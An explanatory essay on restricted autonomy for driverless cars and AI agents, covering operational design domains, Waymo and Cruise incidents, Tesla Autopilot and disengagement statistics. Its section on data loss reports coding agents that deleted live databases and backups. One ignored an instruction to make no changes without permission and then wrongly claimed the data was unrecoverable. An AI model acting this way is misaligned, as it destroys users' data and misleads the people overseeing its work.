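# Does restricting autonomy to narrow conditions make it safe at scale?

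## What restricted autonomy is, and the argument for deploying it

Restricted autonomy means letting a system act without a human, but only under stated conditions, such as certain places, times, tasks or tools. For example, the operator of a driverless taxi maps part of a city, and the taxi carries passengers only on those streets. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a database, can be restricted too. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, might be confined to one project folder. In both cases, the people deploying the system argue that it is safe enough under the permitted conditions, while accepting that it would be unsafe, or at least unproven, without those limits.

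The folder example is a real setting in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its documentation describes a "sandbox", a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. By default, those commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary directory, and any folders the user has added. A command that needs a new internet domain triggers a request for approval. But the user has to switch the sandbox on, and it covers only commands run through the terminal. The agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. The same agent may therefore run without the sandbox on another user's computer.

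Cars have the longer history here and the more settled vocabulary, so most of the terms come from driving.

### The operational design domain

*J3016* (2021), a widely adopted vocabulary standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines a vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, as the operating conditions under which its driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, only in daylight, and never above 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and by one fixed route. A vehicle is inside its ODD only when every condition holds, so the truck is outside its ODD after nightfall even if it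 is on its route.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. Levels 1 to 4 each have an operational design domain (ODD).

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over after a failure or on leaving the ODD | ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | No |
| 1, driver assistance | Human, while the system handles either steering or speed | Human | Yes |
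| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed, human supervises | Human | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | Human, on request | Yes |
| 4, high | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | No |

Level 0 has no automation to limit, and a Level 5 system can by definition drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human reasonably could. Driverless taxis confined to part of a city are Level 4. Developers build Level 3 and 4 systems, unlike those at lower levels, to monitor the limits of their own operational design domain (ODD) and not to operate outside them.

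A Level 4 system can be easier to engineer than a Level 3 one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep out nearly everything that makes driving difficult. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far more ability. Much of the appeal of restricted autonomy is that a narrow enough ODD can make up for limited ability.

J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, and writing one down does not show that the vehicle is safe inside it. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022) states that engineers can guarantee a given level of safety only within an ODD that is both clearly specified and tested, and that they can guarantee no level of safety outside it.

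The ODD also differs from the world the vehicle may meet. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticises J3016 for leaving this relation undefined. Shakeri defines the operational domain as all the terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic in which vehicles move, and the ODD as the subset in which a particular system is designed to operate safely. A developer specifies that subset with a finite list of statements. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the vehicle drives on motorways, that pedestrians are prohibited there, and that the vehicle travels at up to 60 km/h. In the formal version, each statement is true or false at a given time and place.

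Shakeri's formal version changes the condition from a legal prohibition on pedestrians to the absence of pedestrians. A developer can check a prohibition against a map months in advance, but only the car's sensors can check, moment by moment, whether someone is on the road. If a pedestrian climbs the barrier, the car is outside its ODD even though it is still on its route. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, allows for this kind of mismatch by distinguishing the ODD, which records the design intent, from the target operating domain, which records the reality of a specific deployment.

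### Fallback, and the equivalents for AI agents

A vehicle restricted to certain conditions needs a fallback, which SAE International defines as the response to a relevant system failure or to leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for. A Level 3 system prompts a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. A Level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state, without human help. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Stopping in the current lane can also count as a minimal risk condition.

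The standard treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities because a system may have one without the other. A good record of ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence of how well a vehicle handles leaving its ODD. Many problems are resolved before fallback is needed, because operators provide remote assistance, in which human staff respond to the car's requests for help without driving it. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and instruct the car to proceed.

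For AI agents, the nearest thing to this vocabulary comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's action-space, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to do it. A deployer can restrict either one, and the usual means are these:

- **Tools.** An agent with a few predefined tools can do only what those tools do. An agent that controls a whole computer and browser can do whatever a person at the keyboard could.
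- **Data access.** An agent with read-only access to a database cannot corrupt it, though it might still leak what it reads.
- **Spending and time.** A deployer can block payments above a set amount, or limit how long the agent runs unattended.
- **Human approvals.** These range from a person who approves every action to one who may only audit the actions afterwards.

Agents also need a fallback, which is often to stop or to pass the question to a person. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists ways to take agents offline among the framework's recommended limits. But stopping can cause harm. An agent that stops partway through a database change can leave the change incomplete, much as a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle.

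### What restricted autonomy is not

Restricting a system means fixing in advance what it is able to do, while supervising it means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong, as the driver of a Level 2 car must do all the time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction for agents and explains why the company prefers restriction. Anthropic had relied on users to approve Claude Code's actions one at a time, but they approved roughly 93% of the requests and gave each one less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) proposes a sandbox as a remedy, in which the agent works freely within boundaries set in advance.

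Human approval can be one of the conditions that restrict an agent's autonomy, as when the agent needs a signature for payments above some threshold but otherwise runs alone. If a person instead has to review everything an otherwise unlimited agent does, safety depends on that person's attention.

Restriction also differs from inability. A chess program needs no restriction to keep it from emptying a bank account, because it can't do so. A taxi confined to mapped streets could physically drive out of town, and a coding agent confined to one folder could delete files elsewhere if its boundary failed. The distinction is less clear for cars. SAE International observes that ODD limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but may also reflect the vehicle's design or business considerations such as revenue and risk management. If a taxi service avoids freeways, an outsider can't tell from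 this alone whether the cars would fail there or the company has just not chosen to operate there. The company could lift a business limit by deciding to, but would need further engineering to lift a technical one.

### How a restriction reduces expected harm

A simple formula separates the things a restriction can change:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is how much the system operates, counted in miles, tasks or actions. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, and severity is the average damage per failure. A hypothetical fleet that drives 10 million miles, crashes once per million miles, and does $20,000 of damage per crash has an expected harm of $200,000. IMDA and Anthropic both consider only how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Those two factors are enough for judging one deployment, but judging a fleet, or an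 agent with millions of users, requires exposure as a separate factor.

Most restrictions act on failure rate and severity. Clear weather and familiar streets make driving easier, so failures should be rarer, and a 25 mph limit makes the remaining crashes milder. For agents, IMDA lists task complexity as a factor in likelihood, the reversibility of the agent's actions as a factor in impact, and access to external systems as a factor in both. An agent connected to the open web is easier to attack and can do more damage, so cutting the connection lowers both likelihood and impact.

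The single product hides the fact that conditions differ. A fuller version adds up the harm over each kind of condition *i*, such as dry city streets, snow or freeways:

*H* = Σ *E*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *E* is exposure, *r* the failure rate and *s* the severity. A restriction sets *E*ᵢ to zero for every excluded condition, which removes those terms as long as the system stays out of those conditions. The remaining terms can still grow. If a restriction halves both the failure rate and the severity, expected harm falls to a quarter, but quadrupling the fleet's mileage then returns it to its original level. An operator could also cap exposure by running fewer cars, but it makes its money from the miles they drive. Some of a taxi operator's miles replace human driving, which also causes crashes, so those miles should be compared with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable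 roads.

IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, used a version of this reasoning for its own IT support. Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which include security changes and the release of software to live systems.

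### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument that restricted autonomy is safe enough to deploy widely has five premises:

1. Developers can specify the permitted conditions and enforce them.
2. They can show that the failure rate inside those conditions is low.
3. That rate stays acceptable across a whole fleet.
4. The conditions widen only when evidence supports it.
5. A record in narrow conditions predicts performance in wider ones.

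Different people defend different parts of this argument. Safety researchers at the University of York state the first two premises for cars. They say a developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who can't show enough safety may need to restrict the conditions further. Developers assembling a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, can use *Road Vehicles*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization on how to specify an ODD. The best-known attempt to quantify the safety of driverless taxis uses Waymo's crash record. The York conditions concern a single vehicle, however, so the safety of thousands needs a separate argument.

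Of the companies that make agents, Anthropic argues most directly for deploying them. It reasons that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do grows as agents gain ability and access. Agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so holding them back means giving up more and more useful work. Anthropic therefore favors deploying them and capping the possible damage by limiting what they can reach. By the same reasoning, it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too high.

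Governments start from a more cautious position but give similar advice. IMDA tells organisations to limit an agent's risks at the planning stage, and warns that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests checking whether a simpler solution would work, such as dropping a low-value process.

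Nobody can test a car on every road or an agent on every task, but a developer can pick conditions narrow enough to test properly. Failures should be few and mild within those conditions, and the system stops when it reaches their edge. Operating within them produces evidence that no test track could supply, and the developer can tighten the conditions if the evidence is bad. The alternatives have drawbacks too. Keeping autonomy off the road leaves human drivers' crashes in place, and constant supervision becomes less reliable as attention fades. The argument's weakness is that any system becomes safe if its conditions are narrowed far enough, as when a car never leaves the depot. The argument therefore has force only where the safe conditions are still wide enough to be useful.

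The argument for deploying a system whose conditions never change needs only the first three premises. The operator of an airport shuttle on an enclosed track does not have to believe that the shuttle's record predicts how it would perform in city traffic. Premise 5 becomes necessary only when someone widens the conditions. The argument then depends heavily on it, because it allows the old record to count as evidence for the new conditions. Developers can rely on it less if they first test the system in the wider conditions with a safety driver in the car or a person approving the agent's actions.

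Wider autonomy is already under consideration or in place in several of these cases. Dayos intends to reconsider some of its forbidden tickets as safeguards improve. The six cyber agencies, as quoted by ASIS International, tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks". Anthropic reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

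## Can the permitted conditions be specified and enforced?

The first premise is that developers can write down the conditions under which a system may act alone, and can then keep the system inside them. Suppose a developer wants its driverless cars to stay off flooded roads. That limit can fail in three ways:

- The developer never thought of floods, so nothing in the ODD rules them out.
- The ODD rules out floods, but the car's sensors can't tell a flooded road from a wet one.
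- The car detects the flood but doesn't reach a safe state, either because there is nowhere safe to go or because its software picks the wrong manoeuvre.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the problem similarly for automated trucks that run between freight hubs. The developer has to show that a truck measures each condition correctly, recognises when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), and then stops safely. This all depends on the ODD being well written, so a truck could pass every check and still drive into a hazard that nobody listed.

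### Writing the list

There is no way to prove that a list of conditions is complete. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, reviews several published catalogues that developers can use as checklists. One splits the atmosphere alone into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and anything else that obscures the view. Hawkins finds it reassuring that the catalogues overlap so much, but points out that none is guaranteed to be complete, so developers can only judge operational design domains (ODDs) case by case.

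Adding detail to the description helps until it becomes too large to work with. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse list and refining it where experience shows that detail matters, for example if a camera turns out to perform badly in low sun. This is sensible, but some conditions will be listed only after a vehicle has met them on the road.

Listing a condition also doesn't ensure the car can handle it. A 2019 catalogue that Hawkins cites includes police traffic stops among the rare events a developer should plan for. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

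Machine learning makes the permitted conditions harder to specify. Engineers often choose a learned model because they can't fully specify the conditions it will face, and train it on examples instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that land aircraft by camera, and adds that the limits engineers write for the whole system may not match the range of the model's training data. An aircraft could meet every written limit on weather and daylight while its camera captures an image unlike any in the training set.

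### Keeping a vehicle inside its ODD

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson, Warg and colleagues, 2020) proposes four strategies for keeping a vehicle within its ODD. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars, summarises them. The speed cap in the table is Warg's example, and the other examples are hypothetical.

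| Strategy | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the vehicle | Software caps the speed at 60 km/h | The software has a fault |
| Check before accepting the trip | The car refuses a ride if the forecast is for snow | The weather changes on the way |
| Define the limit statically | The map leaves out roads with no hard shoulder | Roadworks close a shoulder after the survey |
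| Measure with sensors while driving | The car looks for standing water | The sensors miss the water or see it too late |

A speed cap depends on almost nothing outside the car, so it is about as reliable as the car's own software. Weather, people and debris can change from one minute to the next, so the developer has to rely on sensors to track them. Shakeri notes that engineers have few standard ways of measuring these conditions.

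If the car doesn't detect that it has left its ODD, it may keep driving normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle in this state that can still drive but can no longer be relied on to stop safely. If something then breaks, whether it stops safely may depend on luck. A vehicle operating near the edge of its ODD could cross in and out many times without detecting it. Most of those crossings would end without incident, so an operator checking the crash record would see nothing wrong.

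It helps if the car can see the edge coming. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes that the system continually forecast its own conditions and issue a warning whenever

Pr(*G*ₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | *D*ₜ) > threshold.

Here *G*ₜ₊ₖ stands for the conditions *k* steps ahead, such as visibility, 𝒢 is the range that the ODD permits, and *D*ₜ is the information available now. A lower threshold triggers a standard warning, and a higher one triggers a critical warning. With hypothetical thresholds of 20% and 60%, a car would issue the standard warning if it estimated a 30% chance of entering thick fog, and the critical warning if it estimated 70%. Low thresholds would make the car give up many drives it could have finished, while high ones would leave less time to hand over control.

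The ODD can also shrink when one of the car's components degrades. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) summarises a proposal by Colwell and colleagues for software that tracks the components' health and makes this adjustment. A car that lost a long-range sensor might drop to a lower maximum speed. All of these methods work only on conditions that somebody has thought to include.

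### Waymo's flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The water swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

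In San Antonio, a Waymo driverless car's sensors detected water on the road, but the car did not stop for it. Waymo concluded that any of its driverless cars might do the same on a faster road, and in May it recalled all 3,791 of them.

Waymo's interim remedy, applied on the day of the incident, narrowed the permitted conditions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, which reduced Waymo's reliance on the cars' response to water. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall.

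Storms in Atlanta tested the interim remedy a month later. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* notes that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on the day of the original incident, so a control triggered by official warnings could have helped there. In Atlanta, the roads flooded before any such alert went out. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others didn't keep the cars out of the water. One car needed recovery, and a handful of others got stuck temporarily.

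AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip in one of the cars, which happened to be carrying a videographer for the newspaper. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then got stuck again under a bridge after taking the lane with more water in it. A Waymo agent had to reverse the car out twice. On one ride, the car picked an unsafe place to stop and also apparently failed to recognise water ahead of it. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

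Waymo, which had already suspended service in San Antonio, then suspended it in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It separately paused its freeway routes because of problems around construction zones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Bloomberg that pausing was right in the short term but that a taxi service has to work in bad weather eventually. That seems correct, and it limits how far narrowing the permitted conditions can solve the problem. San Antonio service resumed in September after five months. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that by then Waymo had both adjusted its weather alerts and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater.

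### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

A fallback such as pulling over can itself injure someone. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian at about 22 mph and sent her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

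Nothing in Koopman's account suggests that the taxi had left its operational design domain (ODD). It was driving below the 25 mph speed limit on a city street, and Cruise had a permit to run it without a safety driver. It pulled over as a fallback, to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the risk in that condition need not be objectively minimal.

The car's collision software mistook what had happened for a side impact, so the car pulled over. The engineering consultancy Exponent attributed the movement to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

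Cruise had remote staff, but the car was already pulling over by the time they connected to it. It stopped early because resistance from the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

If cars had to stay put after every collision, they could block traffic and get in the way of emergency crews, and Cruise's taxis had already annoyed the city by doing both. Cruise's recall statement, quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, describes the defect narrowly as a risk that the car would pull over when it should have remained stationary. To choose correctly between the two, the car has to identify what it hit, and it may do this less reliably than usual just after a collision. Koopman suggests requiring at least a remote operator's approval before the car moves again in a case like this one, which would block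 traffic for some seconds each time.

Accounts differ on how much the driverless car was to blame. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator, concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true. The taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, and Koopman argues that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to most of the dangers other people create. An ODD for public streets can't exclude other people's bad driving the way it can exclude snow or freeways.

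### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Some manufacturers state limits in the manual but don't enforce them in software. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which needs constant human supervision. For years Tesla's manuals described its steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but the software let drivers use it on other roads.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The highway had junctions, so it was outside the conditions intended for Autopilot. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot impose rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict their automated control systems to the conditions they were designed for.

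A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. During that investigation, Tesla told the National Transportation Safety Board that operational design limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use. SAE International's standard partly supports each side, because it assigns every Level 2 feature an operational design domain but leaves supervision to the driver.

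I think the board had the better of this argument on practical grounds.

Location is one of the easiest conditions for a car to check, since checking it takes only a map and a satellite position, while a driver's attention is hard to guarantee. Tesla knew the condition and the car could have checked it, but the company left enforcement to the driver. None of the three failures listed earlier describes this case.

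In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles to add alerts and further checks, including some that apply when drivers use the steering feature outside controlled-access highways. The update did not restrict the feature to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after more crashes in updated cars.

### Limits on an AI agent

Limits are in some ways easier to enforce on AI agents than on vehicles, whose sensors are less reliable in fog or glare. An agent acts by sending commands to other software, which can reject them. If the operating system blocks an agent from writing outside a folder, the block works the same way every time.

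But such limits apply to single actions, and an agent can take hundreds of them in a row. Suppose a company lets an agent that maintains a database delete tables, and also delete backups to save storage. A deleted table can be recovered as long as there is a backup, and deleting the backups does no immediate damage as long as the tables are intact. A developer who assesses separately whether each action can be undone might reasonably allow both. But an agent told to free up disk space could do both, and the data would be permanently lost even though no step exceeded its limit.

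A limit on each action does not necessarily limit the combined effect of many actions. If an agent may make any payment under $500 without approval, it can spend $98,000 in 200 payments of $490. The company can prevent this by capping the total, because payments simply add up. Other actions combine less predictably. An agent that chooses among 10 kinds of action at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a developer can test every kind of action but only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

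One answer is to limit the state of the system as well as the actions. In the database example, the rule might require a recent backup at all times, and the software would refuse any command that would break the rule. This works well for rules that somebody has written, but it does little about a harmful combination of actions that nobody foresaw. Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty when they write an ODD.

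### Data lost within permitted access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it. The only safeguard was a written instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which it had not done before.

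The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, each file took the same name as the one before and overwrote it. Gupta had asked the agent to move the files, but no rule required it to check that each step had succeeded or prohibited it from overwriting files without a copy.

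Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described a larger loss in early 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. The agent was supposed to clean up some duplicate resources, but it worked from the description of the live platform and ran the command that removes everything in it. The command deleted the database, which held about two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the data about a day later. Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection, a setting that makes the host refuse such commands, and had no backup out of the agent's reach. Afterwards Grigorev added both and went back to reviewing destructive commands personally.

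These accounts come from the people affected and don't show how often such losses happen. In all three accounts, the agent did not need to bypass any restrictions to cause the loss.

### Approval by habit

Many deployers rely on approval prompts to catch such mistakes. If the user has not already allowed an action, the agent's software shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Often the user can also allow that kind of command from then on.

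Anthropic's finding that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests is suggestive, but judging how well people review requests requires knowing what share of the harmful ones they refuse. That share can't be calculated from the overall approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. A reviewer who refused 7% at random would match Anthropic's figure and let through 93% of the harmful ones.

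Research on older kinds of prompt suggests that people ignore many of them, but not all. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of people installing phone apps paid attention to the permissions on the screen, and just 3% of those who took a comprehension survey answered all three questions correctly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but less than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. People are more likely to heed a prompt that is rare and clear about the danger.

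This is a reason to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use, which leaves users more attention for the rest. Some users instead switch to automatic approval as they gain experience. The content of the prompt matters too. A person who sees a command to remove some infrastructure has to work out which infrastructure it means, and that was what had gone wrong in Grigorev's case. A prompt that named the live database and gave the number of records in it would be much harder to approve by mistake.

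### How well a map and a permission list bound the worst outcome

A regulator can learn little from a map of permitted streets about how bad a crash there could be. Cruise's taxi did severe harm without ever reaching 20 mph. The most damage one car can do depends mostly on its weight, its speed and the number of people nearby. A regulator can estimate that worst case before the first trip, and it stays about the same from one street to the next.

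How well a permission list limits harm depends on what it allows. An agent that can write only to a folder of copies can't destroy much, and the operating system enforces that limit more reliably than any sensor could keep a car out of floodwater. Once the list includes a login to a live system, the agent could at worst destroy everything that login can reach. Deleting a million records may take the same command as deleting ten, and the permission's wording doesn't distinguish between them.

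A deployer can estimate this worst case by assuming that the agent uses all its permissions in the most damaging order. It can then move anything it must not lose to a place where the agent can't access it. Grigorev's database and its backups disappeared together because the agent had access to both. A daily copy in an account that the agent could not log in to would have limited the permanent loss to a day's work.

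## What disengagement reports do and do not show

The second premise is that developers can show a low failure rate inside the permitted conditions. The best-known public evidence on this came from California. From 2014 until April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's roads to report their disengagements to it. A disengagement is an event in which the car or its safety driver switches off automated driving because of a failure or a safety concern. Each year, the trade press ranked the companies by test miles per disengagement.

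### What companies had to report

Companies with a California permit to test autonomous cars had to report disengagements, whether or not the cars had a safety driver. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the car detects a failure of its technology or when safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with no driver, it covers any deactivation that safety requires. Each year, companies reported on the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

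If every disengagement were a failure, miles per disengagement would be the inverse of the failure rate. A car that averaged 2,000 miles per disengagement would fail 0.5 times per 1,000 miles.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) reports that companies drove more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest reporting year. That was about double the 4.5 million reported in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Neither total includes miles driven in simulation, on private roads, in other states, or with systems below Level 3.

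Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the industry, compiled the main companies' 2025 figures from the state's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*. The 2020 figures come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements, 2025 | Miles per disengagement, 2025 | Miles per disengagement, 2020 |
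|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 1,627 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 29,945 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 5,034 |

The DMV warns that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Taken at face value, the table would mean that Zoox's cars were three times as reliable as Waymo's in 2025, and that Waymo's cars had become less reliable since 2020, while the company grew to more than a million passenger trips a month in California. There are several reasons to take the DMV's warning seriously.

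### Apple's change of definition

Companies had a lot of freedom in deciding which events to report, and their choices could greatly change the reported rate. Apple, which was then testing self-driving cars, counted 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018, or about one every 0.3 miles. In July 2018 it began reporting only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

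Apple's figure therefore improved more than 6,000-fold. The software may have improved too, but the new definition must account for nearly all of the change. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* summarises a letter in which Apple told the DMV that its earlier reports had been over-inclusive. Apple had told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. This cautious way of testing made Apple's record look like the worst in the state.

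The regulation left room for both ways of counting, because someone had to judge when safety "requires" a takeover. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, wrote that its drivers sometimes disengaged as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Even the California DMV has described the duty in two ways. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the old regulation is narrower.

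*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared companies' crash reports with their disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found that the disengagement reports left out some disengagements recorded in the crash reports.

### Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles to 646

Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, went 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and only 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog presents this as a sign that the technology is unready. But a company's overall figure depends on where it tests as well as on how well its cars drive:

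miles per disengagement = 1 / Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of test miles in condition *i*, such as quiet suburbs or a busy downtown, and *r*ᵢ is disengagements per mile in that condition. If a company moves miles from easy conditions to hard ones, its overall figure gets worse even if every *r*ᵢ stays the same.

Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025. At its 2024 rate it would have had about 77, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. New, harder driving conditions might explain the increase, if Nuro's cars performed exactly as before in the old ones. If half of the 2025 miles were in harder conditions, the cars would have had to disengage once every 383 miles there, about five times the old rate. If only a fifth were, they would have had to disengage once every 173 miles, about 12 times the old rate.

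Disengagement rates could plausibly differ fivefold between a quiet suburb and a busy downtown, so a large shift in where Nuro tested could explain the whole fall, though a small shift probably couldn't. Worse software or more cautious safety drivers could also have caused the fall.

The disengagement reports can't settle whether restricting autonomy to narrow conditions makes it safe, because the state didn't collect miles by type of road. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but broke down their miles only by car and month. People outside Nuro can therefore count its disengagements on city streets, but can't calculate the rate per mile driven there.

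The new Lucid vehicle is an unlikely explanation, because Nuro began its round-the-clock tests of the Lucid Gravity robotaxi in December 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*), just after the reporting year closed. For the same reason, the figure of 646 is weak evidence about how that robotaxi performs. In May 2026, the DMV granted Nuro a permit to test it without a safety driver, and those tests began in November in Palo Alto and three neighbouring cities.

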